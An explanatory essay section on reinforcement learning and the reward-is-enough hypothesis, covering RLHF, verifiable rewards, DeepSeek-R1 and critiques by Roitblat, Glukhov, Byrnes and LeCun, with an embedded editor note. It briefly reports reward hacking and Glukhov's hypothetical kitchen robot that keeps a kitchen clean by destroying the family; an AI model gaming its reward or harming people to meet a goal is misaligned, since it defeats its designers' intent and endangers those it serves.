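# The reward-is-enough hypothesis and the era-of-experience program

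## What is reinforcement learning, and how does it differ from learning from human data?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The reward is a number that measures progress towards a goal, such as winning a game or passing a test. Two claims give this method a far larger role than an ordinary engineering technique. The reward-is-enough hypothesis, from *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), is that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise reward. The era-of-experience program, from *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), is based on the forecast that AI systems will soon learn mainly from their own interaction with the world rather than from what people have written and judged.

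People arguing about these claims can easily confuse three questions: whether behaviour that maximises reward would have to be intelligent, whether learning can find such behaviour, and whether the result would do what people want. Answering yes to one doesn't answer the others. All three rely on a few basic terms, most of which a toy example can introduce.

### Agent, environment and reward

The agent is the system that chooses actions, and the environment is everything outside it that responds to them. At each time step, the agent receives an observation and chooses an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a reward. Silver and colleagues count only the decision-making part as the agent, so a robot's arms and cameras belong to the environment, as do any people it deals with. They write the agent as a function, $A_t = \alpha(H_t)$, which takes the history $H_t$ of everything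 observed and done so far and gives the next action. Researchers call this rule the policy. The agent learns by changing its policy, which can be a table with one entry per situation or a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards, which are scores that don't tell it what the right action was. In supervised learning, the more familiar kind of machine learning, every example comes with its correct answer. Rewards also often come late. A chess program may get no reward for forty moves and then lose, and it has to work out which moves caused the loss.

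So the agent's target is the return, the total reward over time, and the next reward matters only as a part of it. The usual formula counts later rewards for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. Only the next reward counts when $\gamma$ is 0, while distant rewards count almost as much as near ones when it is close to 1. A value below 1 also keeps the sum finite when the interaction never ends. Silver and colleagues also allow a plain sum over a fixed number of steps or the average reward per step instead of a discounted sum.

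### A corridor with a reward at the end

For example, an agent walks down a corridor of three squares, A, B and C, with an exit after C. It starts at A and moves one square per step. The step through the exit gives a reward of 1 and ends the walk; every other step gives 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the return from C is 1, the return from B is $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, and the return from A is $0 + 0 + 0.81 \times 1 = 0.81$.

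The agent does not start with these numbers. It has to estimate them, and a learned estimate of the return to expect from a given situation is a value function. Suppose every estimate starts at 0. A simple method called temporal-difference learning corrects the estimate $V$ for a square as soon as the agent leaves it. Here it moves the estimate halfway towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next square:

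$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,r + 0.9\,V(s') - V(s)\,\right]$$

On the first walk, the steps out of A and B don't change their estimates, because the reward and the estimate for the next square are both 0. Only the last step changes an estimate, raising C's from 0 to 0.5. On the second walk, the step out of B leads to a square with an estimate of 0.5, so B's estimate rises to half of $0.9 \times 0.5$, about 0.23. A's estimate doesn't rise until the third walk.

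| Completed walks | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Estimate for C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| In the limit | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Value spreads backwards from the reward, at first by one square per walk. Once it has spread, a step from A to B counts as progress immediately, even though the reward is still two steps away.

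If we add a side door at A that gives an immediate reward of 0.5 and ends the walk, walking on is still better, because it is worth 0.81. But if the agent happens to try the door first and then always takes the action with the highest estimate, it will keep using the door forever, since its estimate for walking on is still 0. It would take six complete walks to raise that estimate above 0.5; after five it is only 0.41. Exploration means trying actions whose results are unknown in order to find better behaviour, and here the agent's estimates would favour the door at the start of all six walks. In a short corridor, a few random choices are enough. With fifty squares and a side door on each, an agent that flipped a coin at every square would reach the exit about once in $10^{15}$ walks.

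The right choice also depends on the discount. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the exit is worth only 0.25 from A, so the door becomes the right choice even though the rewards are the same.

A world model, which is a learned predictor of what will happen after each possible action, can save the agent a lot of walking. In one walk, the agent can record that A leads to B, B to C and C to the exit, with rewards of 0, 0 and 1. It can then calculate 0.81 for A without taking another step. Researchers call this kind of calculation planning. Errors in the model carry over into the plan, and most environments are much harder to predict than a corridor.

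In a game, the opponent is part of the agent's environment. In self-play, the agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponent improves along with it. AlphaZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi, learned this way from a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the end of the game.

### Learning from what people wrote and preferred

Large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, start with pretraining, in which developers train a model to predict a large body of text or other data, most of it made by people. The model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the right answer is whatever the writer put next. There is no reward, and a wrong guess has no effect on the text that follows. In the corridor example, this would amount to learning to predict each next step from the logs of thousands of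 other people's walks. The model would learn to reach the exit without any exploration if most of the walkers reached it, but it would learn to take the side door if they all did that.

The data are no longer purely human. Anthropic trained Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, on public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic (machine-generated) data.

A model that predicts web pages well does not necessarily do what a user asks. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) addressed this problem with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They hired 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to prompts. Using about 13,000 prompts, the team trained GPT-3, OpenAI's pretrained model, to imitate such answers. The contractors then ranked the model's own answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the team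 trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts without human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the language model towards higher scores. The contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

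That last step is trial and error, since the data are the model's own answers, but the reward is a forecast of a rater's opinion. Silver and Sutton call such rewards human prejudgement, because somebody decides whether an action is good before anyone has seen its consequences. A grounded reward, in their terms, measures those consequences. People can supply grounded rewards too. Somebody who eats a cake and reports that it was tasty is measuring a consequence, while an expert who approves the recipe is prejudging it.

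The distinction between a person's rating of an answer and the answer's consequences is not always sharp. If a poem's whole purpose is to please its reader, the reader's rating more or less measures the consequence. The distinction matters most for things like medical advice or a proposed experiment, where an answer can look right to the rater and still fail.

### Learning from results that a program can check

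Outcome-based reinforcement learning also starts from a pretrained model, but it replaces the rater with a check. For example, the model earns its reward for answering a mathematics problem correctly or writing code that passes its tests. This method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the dominant approach for building reasoning models and agents.

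The vocabulary of the corridor carries over. In the formulation that *DéjàQ* (2026) gives, each token is an action, and each action simply adds its token to the text so far. Training maximises the expected value of

$$r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ is the model's complete answer, and $r$ is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails. The second term is a penalty. It grows as the policy $\pi$ drifts away from a reference version of the model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets its weight. With a pretrained model as the reference, the formula therefore has a pull towards human text built into it, even though no person does any scoring.

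*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero. The company applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without first training it on worked human solutions. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. Rules checked the final answers, test cases checked the code, and attempts in the required format earned a further reward. The algorithm then scored each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all 16 attempts have the right format but only 4 are correct, and correctness earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer 0. The average for correctness is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and the tokens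 in the wrong ones less likely.

This is cruder than the corridor method in that it has no value function, so every token in an attempt gets the same score, including those in any bad step of a solution that came out right. Also, if all 16 attempts fail in the same way, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question.

A corridor agent can find the exit by chance, but a model that produced random tokens would almost never solve a competition problem. Pretraining gives reinforcement learning some successes to learn from. DeepSeek's model already averaged 15.6% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, when its reinforcement learning began, and the training raised that to 77.9%. Silver and Sutton themselves observe that language models relied less on exploration because of what they had absorbed from human data.

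A check of this kind counts as a grounded reward if it measures a consequence, such as whether a program works when it is run. Comparing an answer with an answer key measures agreement with whoever wrote the key, so it is closer to human data than the word "verifiable" suggests.

Developers also combine the methods. DeepSeek's researchers trained R1, the finished model, with both checked rewards and reward models for helpfulness and safety. The preferences used to train the helpfulness model came from another DeepSeek language model, DeepSeek-V3, whereas Ouyang and colleagues had used contractors. The final stage had 1,700 training steps, and the team used the preference rewards only in the last 400 because longer training on them risked reward hacking, in which a model gets high reward in a way its designer did not intend.

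RLHF and outcome-based training usually differ in both their prompts and the source of the reward, so the checked reward may not explain everything that sets recent reasoning models apart. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) varied prompts and reward sources separately. On mathematics and code, models trained on chat prompts with a reward model came close to models trained on mathematics problems with a checker.

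### The two texts and their authors

Richard Sutton introduced temporal-difference learning in the 1980s and has since received the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. David Silver, his former doctoral student according to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, is best known for AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the leading human players of Go. Their co-authors on the 2021 paper, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup, had been publishing on reinforcement learning with Sutton since the 1990s. The four proposed that a single goal, maximising reward, might be enough to drive animals or machines to behave intelligently in so many different ways. Silver and Sutton wrote the 2025 essay as a chapter for an MIT Press book, *Designing an Intelligence*, after language models had come to dominate the field using largely different methods. They argued that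 as high-quality human data ran short, the data for further progress would come from the agent's own experience.

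## What does the reward-is-enough hypothesis claim?

*Reward is enough* was published in 2021 in volume 299 of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. Its main claim is that "intelligence, and its associated abilities, can be understood as subserving the maximisation of ..." by an agent acting in its environment. To subserve something is to help bring it about, so on this view an animal sees, remembers and communicates because doing so gets it more reward.

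The reward here is a scalar, meaning a single number rather than a list of separate scores. The sentence stating the hypothesis leaves this open, so Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) settled the point in *Scalar reward is not enough* before disputing the hypothesis. They found that the hypothesis's four authors define reward this way and think a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and different attitudes to risk.

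AI researchers have more often given each ability its own goal, such as recognising objects for perception or parsing sentences for language. According to McGill University course slides based on Silver and colleagues, this approach has led to great progress in specialised areas but great difficulty in combining the abilities. If an agent instead had one overarching goal, its abilities would develop together, and the goal would explain why each of them matters to the agent.

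"Reward is enough" makes several claims, and one can accept some without the others. The first is that in a rich environment, behaviour that maximises reward must show many of the abilities people associate with intelligence. The second is that this holds for many simple rewards, so the choice of reward hardly matters. Its authors also favour reward maximisation as a route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad and flexible abilities like a person's. This route depends on a further conjecture, that agents learning by trial and error will in practice find behaviour that maximises reward.

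### How a reward can demand an ability

We can illustrate the first claim by changing the corridor from the previous section. Suppose a lamp at A shines red or green, each half the time, and square C now has two exits. The reward of 1 is behind the left exit if the lamp was red and behind the right exit if it was green. The agent can't see the lamp from C.

With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that remembers the colour still gets a return of 0.81 from A. An agent without memory has to guess, so its expected return is only $0.5 \times 0.81 = 0.405$. If the side door at A still gives a reward of 0.5, the agent without memory does best to leave immediately. No policy without memory can reach an expected return of 0.81, even though remembering itself earns no reward.

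Similarly, how much perception the agent needs depends on what it stands to gain from it. Suppose the lamp is behind the agent, and turning to look immediately reduces its reward by $c$ but takes no extra time. Looking and walking on is worth $0.81 - c$, which is better than taking the side door whenever $c$ is below 0.31. But if the lamp is red nine times out of ten, an agent that always takes the left exit already gets $0.9 \times 0.81 = 0.729$, so it should look only if $c$ is at most 0.081.

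The second claim is that an agent can need the same ability under different rewards. If the exit led to food or money instead of points, the agent would need its memory just as much. According to Vamplew and colleagues, "Reward is enough" suggests several possible rewards for a squirrel, including survival time, reproductive success and the avoidance of pain. A squirrel would need to find food and escape predators under any of these.

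Not every reward has this effect, though. If the agent received 1 per step for standing at A, it could stand there forever for a return of $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, with no memory or perception. Standing still might be difficult in a more complicated world, which is why the argument relies heavily on the richness of the environment. The McGill lecturer considers the natural world rich enough. Some simulated worlds may be too, but most environments that reinforcement learning researchers use are not.

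In an interview with the psychologist Stephen José Hanson (AIhub, *What is AI?*, 2021), Sutton gave two examples of a simple goal producing complexity. In evolution, reproduction led to all the variety of living things. AlphaZero, given only the goal of winning, develops subtle notions such as the safety of the king.

### Perception and social intelligence

An ordinary image classifier learns from labelled pictures and usually receives the same penalty for every mistake of the same kind. An agent in the world also has to decide where to look. The McGill slides give the example of feeling for keys in a pocket, where moving the fingers is part of perceiving. Turning one's head takes time and may have other disadvantages, and a city requires different perceptual skills than a forest does. A single return can reflect all of this, as in the lamp example. Vamplew and colleagues object that the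 trade-off between the penalties for looking and for misperceiving need not be linear or constant over time.

On social intelligence, "Reward is enough" argues that other people are part of the environment and respond to what the agent does, so an agent that can anticipate their responses will usually get more reward than one that can't. This avoids defining social skill separately. Vamplew and colleagues think this account leaves out something important about cooperation, in which partners with different needs have to find a compromise they all accept.

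### Language

Language is a harder case because another general-purpose goal, next-word prediction, already works well. By the time the four authors wrote, pretraining on it had produced major advances without a separate objective for grammar or summarising. They therefore argue that prediction may not produce everything people do with language. According to the McGill slides' summary, people mix language with other actions and observations, and they talk for a purpose in a particular situation.

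If agents use language to get reward, a sentence is an action whose value depends on what happens after somebody hears it. In the simplest corridor case, one agent stays at A, where it can see the lamp, while a second starts at B and can't. Both receive the reward if the second agent picks the correct exit. Without communication, the second agent's expected return from B is $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$. If the first agent makes one sound for red and any other distinct sound for green, and the second has learned what they mean, the return doubles to 0.9.

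Experiments have gone further than this toy case. Vamplew and colleagues cite work in which reward-maximising agents developed their own linguistic structures, including compositionality, where the meaning of a phrase depends on the meanings of its parts. They therefore accept that a single reward is enough for agents to develop and use language.

Some critics doubt that reward maximization can account for the full complexity of human language. People also use language to strengthen relationships, show emotion and mislead each other, and these purposes can conflict. For example, a speaker may want to persuade somebody to do something without damaging their long-term trust. I don't think this example settles the matter, because a return that covers a long enough period already falls if lost trust leads to less reward later.

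Hanson raised an older difficulty in AIhub's interview. When a child says "we go to the store" and the mother corrects it to "went", the child may repeat "go". It is hard to say what reward is teaching the child grammar. Critics used such cases against behaviourism, the school of psychology that tried to explain behaviour without referring to anything inside the mind. Sutton replied that reinforcement learning is not behaviourism, since its researchers study the algorithms inside the mind. That is a fair answer to the comparison with behaviourism, but it doesn't explain what reward the child is learning from.

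### Generalisation, imitation and general intelligence

"Reward is enough" (2021) considers generalisation within one complex environment, where an agent keeps meeting situations that differ from its past experience and has to apply what it learned earlier to go on getting reward. Researchers often test generalisation differently, by moving a system from one task to another. Vamplew and colleagues agree that pursuing reward in one environment can produce generalisation across situations. They are more doubtful about new tasks, because an agent that has only ever observed one reward has no basis for adapting if that reward changes significantly.

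They do not dispute what the hypothesis claims about imitation, knowledge or learning. Imitation could increase an agent's reward. For example, an agent that sees another walker take the left exit after a red lamp can avoid some failed trials, and it has a reason to stop copying when the other walker does badly.

General intelligence is the most ambitious case. Hanson asked Sutton whether the claim was that an agent trying to maximise reward in some general context would become generally intelligent, and Sutton called this "not unfair". In their 2025 essay, Silver and Sutton repeat the argument that even a single reward may be enough for broadly capable intelligence if the agent optimises it very effectively, because achieving a simple goal in a complex environment may often take a wide variety of skills. They add that the environment may contain people and that the reward may come from human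 feedback.

The agent is general in that it can do many things, but it does them all in pursuit of one reward. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that this does not, on the surface, give users an AI they can steer towards whatever they want. A very capable agent could satisfy the hypothesis completely and still be of no use to anyone else.

Sutton's definition of intelligence makes part of the claim close to a truism. Following the computer scientist John McCarthy, he defines intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. He regards it as a matter of degree and says that cats are really intelligent. If rewards express goals, then a general ability to maximise reward is intelligence "almost by definition", as he told Hanson. The more informative claim is that this ability will bring with it perception, language and other abilities. A critic in TechTalks' *Building artificial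 intelligence* (2021) calls even that claim too vague to mean much.

### Why not prediction, human data or evolution?

If one general goal can produce many abilities, why must that goal be reward? The McGill slides cover the main alternatives.

Unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in data without labels, gives an agent no goal for choosing its actions. An agent in the corridor could predict perfectly which exit has the reward and still have no reason to walk there. The world may also be too complex to model completely, so an agent needs goals to decide which parts are worth modelling.

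Supervised learning provides actions to copy, but they suit the teacher's environment and goal. Likewise, when a language model has only been pretrained, the purposes behind its output come from the people who wrote its training text.

The lecturer argues that even a very large dataset would not solve this problem, because the real world is much larger and richer than any dataset. How serious this limitation is also depends on how well a system can generalise beyond its data.

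Evolution is closer to a special case of the hypothesis than a rival to it. Natural intelligence emerged from the maximisation of reproductive success, which one can treat as a reward, but AI systems may face a much broader range of goals. Vamplew and colleagues point out that even if evolution maximises a single reward, a squirrel may not, because animals have separate drives such as hunger, thirst and social bonding.

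### The problem and its solution

Hanson complained that the 2021 paper had too little about how an agent builds internal models. Sutton replied that the paper couldn't cover this because it was about the problem. He said in AIhub's interview that reward is enough "for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution". On this view, an agent needs a model of the world to get reward, and the reward is enough of a specification to drive the creation of that model.

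Sutton compared this with the work of David Marr, a neuroscientist who distinguished three levels of explaining a system: what it computes and why, which algorithm it uses, and what physical machinery runs it. For Sutton, reinforcement learning belongs mainly to the first level. A neural network is one possible choice of algorithm at the second level.

In the lamp example, a proof that the best policy uses memory does not provide a method for learning that policy. The same is true of the fifty-square corridor, where random choices almost never lead to the exit. The conjecture that trial and error will succeed in practice therefore needs separate evidence. The McGill lecturer describes efficient reward maximisation as the challenge for reinforcement learning researchers.

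### How it differs from the reward hypothesis

Sutton is also known for the older reward hypothesis, which is that every goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) treat it as deeply connected to the reward-is-enough hypothesis but distinct from it, and study only the older hypothesis.

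The reward hypothesis is about whether some reward can express a given goal, while the reward-is-enough hypothesis is about what abilities an agent would need to maximise a given reward. Either could be true without the other. Perhaps no single number can capture some human goals, but a hungry animal would still need perception and memory to find food. Or perhaps a number can capture every goal, but an agent could maximise most of those numbers without much intelligence.

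Bowling and colleagues point out that if rewards can express all goals and intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI. *Agent-centric learning* (2025) traces the reward-is-enough hypothesis to the same two ideas.

The hypothesis claims that reward is enough to produce intelligence, which could be true even if there were other ways to produce it. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes the hypothesis as a summary of a different claim, that reinforcement learning is a necessary component of a general problem solver.

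---

This note is for the editor and is not part of the section. I did not use the copy of the 2021 paper (S7). The tool had blocked access to the paper, with an instruction not to look for it under another address, and the researcher's question to you about this copy was still unanswered. The section therefore lacks the pebble example, the paper's own concessions (no guarantee about the experience needed, innate knowledge, environments where learning fails) and some detail on individual abilities. The corridor examples are mine. I used only the lecturer's own text from the McGill slides, not the page of the paper reproduced there. Section 1 already uses S7, so your decision about the copy affects that section too.

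## Could the hypothesis turn out to be false?

Herbert Roitblat argues in TechTalks that the reward-is-enough hypothesis is circular. On his reading, Silver and his co-authors define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success by reward, and then offer reward maximisation as an explanation of intelligence. He compares this to a character in a Molière play who explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing property. If Roitblat is right, the hypothesis has no content, so no observation could refute it.

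### What would count against it

One version of the hypothesis is trivially true. For any behaviour, we can define a reward of 1 for each action that belongs to it and 0 for every other action, and the behaviour then maximises that reward. For example, if we rewarded the agent in the lamp corridor for naming the lamp's colour at C, the best policy would use memory.

The hypothesis is about simple rewards that nobody chose in order to produce a particular ability. A reward for leaving by the correct exit comes closer, since the agent is rewarded for leaving and not for remembering. Even so, the corridor is a contrived environment in which memory happens to help. A fair test would have to fix both the reward and the environment before anyone knew which abilities would be useful.

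If researchers found a policy that earned the maximum possible reward in a world full of other agents without anticipating what those agents would do, it would be a counterexample to the claim that maximising reward there requires social intelligence. If abilities appeared only under a few carefully tuned rewards, the claim that the choice of reward hardly matters would be wrong. And if powerful learners in rich environments kept getting stuck on simple behaviour, however much experience they had, this would count against the conjecture that trial and error will succeed in practice.

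A defender could always reply that the environment wasn't rich enough, but this reply makes Roitblat's charge correct unless the defender can define richness without mentioning the abilities that appear.

Roitblat also borrows an argument that Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made about evolution. The decorated triangular spaces between the arches of St Mark's in Venice exist because arches leave gaps, though they may look like the purpose of the design. Similarly, an ability can be a by-product, so finding it in a successful agent doesn't show that the reward required it. A more informative test would be to change the environment so that the ability no longer increases reward, train a new agent and see whether the ability still appears.

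### Optimal policies and learned policies

Even where the best policy requires an ability, a real agent may never find that policy. *Reward is not the optimization target* illustrates this with value iteration, a procedure that calculates the best policy from a full description of the environment. The procedure spreads the value of a distant reward back to every state from which the agent can reach it. If a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, the calculated policy would be to travel there to take it. A person who has never tried the drug has not learned to value it this way and may never make the trip.

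A different problem is that an agent may do well without the ability. An agent with no memory that always takes the left exit gets 90% of the best possible return when the lamp is red nine times out of ten, and 99% when it is red 99 times out of 100. No real agent maximises reward perfectly, so it matters how much reward an agent would lose without the ability, and we can't learn this from a proof about optimal policies. Competition can make the loss much larger. A rival who controlled the lamp could show green every time, and the agent that always goes left would get nothing.

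Roitblat's other main objection is that rewards can only select among actions that are already available. A mouse put in a cave won't learn to fly and navigate by sonar. In evolution, mutation and recombination supply the alternatives, and in AI the designers do. AlphaZero started with the rules of the game, the board position as its input, the possible moves as its output and a method for searching ahead. Roitblat therefore credits much of its success to the people who had reduced the game to this form.

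He is right that a reward doesn't supply alternatives. But selecting among simple actions can produce complex behaviour that nobody supplied, as when a program combines legal chess moves into a plan. His point about the designers seems stronger to us than his point about selection, because a generally intelligent agent would have to work out for itself how to represent a new problem.

Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, similarly distinguishes optimisation from invention. A message can be protected from errors by repeating each bit, and he accepts that evolution could find the best number of repetitions. But he denies that an agent trained on a single reward could invent block codes, which add a short summary to each block of data so that the receiver can correct errors in the block.

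His example doesn't establish this. Sending each bit three times takes 12 bits for a 4-bit message and lets the receiver correct any single error. The Hamming code, a simple block code, does the same with 7 bits. An agent that earned reward for correct messages and lost some for each bit sent could therefore have a reason to prefer the Hamming code, but whether it would find that code depends on the learning method.

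### Economic man and the kitchen robot

Glukhov, a researcher at JPMorgan Chase, compares the hypothesis with *Homo economicus*, the model of a person who rationally maximises wealth. He thinks that model fails for innovators, whose expected financial reward is typically negligible or slightly negative because the rest of society captures most of the benefit. It also fails for many criminals, who would earn more over a lifetime by doing something else. A person can also start only a limited number of companies, so there is little opportunity to learn the expected reward by trial and error.

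These examples show that people don't simply maximise money. The hypothesis allows for other rewards, so a defender could say that the innovator is maximising personal fulfilment. But if the only evidence for this reward is that the person became an innovator, the explanation is as empty as Roitblat says. A better reply is that people are imperfect learners who misjudge their prospects. This reply is compatible with the claim about what maximising reward would require, but it makes human behaviour weaker evidence for that claim.

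Glukhov also rejects the defence that reinforcement learning differs from behaviourism because its agents have internal states. B. F. Skinner, the leading radical behaviourist, didn't deny that such states exist. He thought an organism's genetic and environmental history explained its behaviour, and that what people observe by introspection was a by-product. Sutton's reply to Hanson, that his field studies the algorithms inside the mind, identifies a real difference in method. But the hypothesis itself may not differ much from Skinner's view, since it also explains abilities by their consequences.

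Glukhov's most direct counterexample involves a kitchen robot. Silver and his co-authors had argued that a robot maximising cleanliness must develop a range of abilities, including the social skill to get children to make less mess. Glukhov replies that it could destroy the utensils, the pets and the family, which would keep the kitchen clean for good. Besides warning about safety, the example challenges the claim that the robot must develop social skills, because it wouldn't need to persuade children who were no longer there.

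The example is weaker evidence against the general claim about intelligence, because a robot might need a lot of perception and planning to overpower a household and get away with it. But the example does show that it's hard to predict which abilities a reward will require, because there may be a way to get the reward that nobody has thought of.

### Parts of a mind that need their own signals

In *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), which shares its title with Glukhov's paper, Steven Byrnes asks how to design the brain of a bird that has to learn to sing. If better singing brings more reward, a bad singer will find practice unrewarding and go foraging instead, although it needs the practice most. If practice is more rewarding the worse it sounds, the bird has a reason to sing badly. Rewarding improvement doesn't work either, because a bird that improves slowly would give up.

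Byrnes's solution, which he says also evolved, is to use two reward signals. The part of the brain that controls the song gets more reward when the song sounds better, while the part that decides whether to practise gets more when the song sounds worse.

In principle, a single reward could be enough here, because an agent maximises its return rather than its next reward. Suppose foraging gives a reward of 2 a day and bad singing gives 1, but singing gives 5 after 30 days of practice. A bird that practises instead of foraging loses 30 in total and then gains 3 a day, so it makes up the loss after ten more days. A commenter on Byrnes's post similarly argued that an experienced agent would notice its early progress and find it worthwhile to see how far it could go. But a young bird lacks this experience and may not live long enough to get it. The second signal gets the bird to practise without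 first having to discover that practice is worthwhile.

Byrnes's other example is a camper who hears a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him. If his whole brain then changed to make such a bad experience less likely, he would become less keen on camping, which is reasonable. But he would also become less likely to open his eyes when he heard scuttling, and his visual system would become less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider. Perception needs to learn from something other than the main reward to avoid this kind of wishful thinking. Byrnes thinks low-level sensory processing in the brain learns purely by prediction.

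The commenter replied that reward would eventually teach an agent to change its behaviour rather than its view of the world. Byrnes answered that in his example the interpretation itself affects the reward, so the agent gains by misperceiving. I think much depends on where the reward comes from. If the environment supplies it, an agent that fails to recognise a spider is still penalised for being bitten. But a brain has to calculate its own rewards, partly from what it perceives, so training every part of it with a single reward signal can corrupt the perception that the reward depends on.

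Byrnes also objects that the hypothesis treats two kinds of learning as one. He considers it trivial if it means that evolution, by maximising reproductive success, was enough to produce perception and language, but mostly false if it means that one reward signal trains everything an animal learns during its life. He argues that brains also use prediction, other training signals and circuits that don't learn. He conceded in the comments that any given motivation could probably be produced by some possible reward signal, but designers may have no way to calculate that signal.

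### How much can an agent learn from a reward?

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, objected in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) that a reward is a single number and gives a learner very little information, so an agent that learns only from rewards needs a huge number of trials. He preferred to train a world model to predict observations, so that the system learns mostly from prediction and reward has a fairly minor role.

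The result of a game that ends in a win or a loss carries at most one bit of information, however many moves it took. When DeepSeek's model started reinforcement learning with a success rate of 15.6%, learning whether an attempt was correct gave at most about 0.62 bits on average. In the fifty-square corridor, where random choices reach the exit about once in $10^{15}$ walks, the result of a walk gives only about $5 \times 10^{-14}$ bits on average. A single camera image can contain many thousands of bits.

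In the conversation AIhub published, Sutton explained to Hanson how an agent can learn from more than the final reward. A chess program's value function estimates whether it is winning long before the game ends. Each rise or fall in that estimate is a secondary signal, which psychologists call secondary reinforcement. Sutton gave the example of a researcher who feels good about winning a grant before the money has made anything easier.

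This is a good answer to the worry that feedback comes too rarely. It is less convincing as an answer to LeCun, because the value function has to learn from rewards and can't predict one it has never come across.

An agent can also learn by predicting its observations, as LeCun recommends. Sutton, who is "totally on board with models", doesn't object to this. Byrnes expected defenders to reply that a system with several training signals is just a more sophisticated reinforcement learner. He was willing to accept that, but he hadn't got that impression from the 2021 paper or its title.

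### A theorem about world models

Sutton's view that an agent needs a model to get reward isn't always true, since the corridor agent can learn to reach the exit using only value estimates. But *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for agents that can achieve many different goals.

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can always see which state it is in, it can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities never change. The agent receives a goal, such as reaching state B and then moving directly to C. A goal can also offer alternatives, and its depth $n$ is the number of steps in the longest alternative. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. The theorem doesn't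 depend on how the agent learned or how it works inside.

Let $P$ be the true probability that a certain action in one state leads to another state. Richens and colleagues proved that someone who observes only the agent's choices can calculate an estimate $\hat{P}$ that satisfies

$$|\hat{P}-P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For example, suppose the corridor's exit leads back to A, and an attempt to walk from B to C succeeds 80% of the time. If $\delta$ is 0.1 and the agent can handle goals of depth 101, the estimate is within 0.06 of the true probability. If $\delta$ is 0.9, the agent may have only a tenth of the best possible chance of reaching its goal, and the same accuracy requires a depth of 901. So even a fairly unreliable agent must contain accurate information about its environment if it can handle long enough goals.

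The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose it can either walk or wait on its first move. We give it a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can wait first and then succeed in at most $k$ of ten attempts to walk from B to C, or it can walk first and then succeed in more than $k$ of them. Its first move shows which bet it has chosen.

With a success rate of 80%, the chance of more than seven successes in ten attempts is about 68%, so an optimal agent walks first at $k=7$. The chance of at most eight successes is about 62%, so it waits at $k=8$. Dividing this switching point of eight by the ten attempts gives an estimate of 0.8. An agent with $\delta = 0.5$ might not switch until nine, which would give 0.9. More attempts make the estimate more accurate, and we can repeat the procedure for every action and pair of states.

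Richens and colleagues also tested a version of this method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals and so violated the theorem's assumptions. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

This result avoids the problem of emptiness. Older representation theorems show that if an agent's choices are consistent enough, we can describe it as maximising some utility given some beliefs. Richens and colleagues point out that we may be able to do this even for an agent that acts at random and has learned nothing about the world. Their theorem starts from measurable success in a real environment and recovers that environment's actual probabilities.

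Even under the theorem, the agent may know little about rare events. With $\delta = 0.1$ and a depth of 101, the error for an event with a probability of 0.001 could be almost five times that probability. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses the information to plan. Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes may reveal nothing useful about the probabilities, so such an agent need not have a world model.

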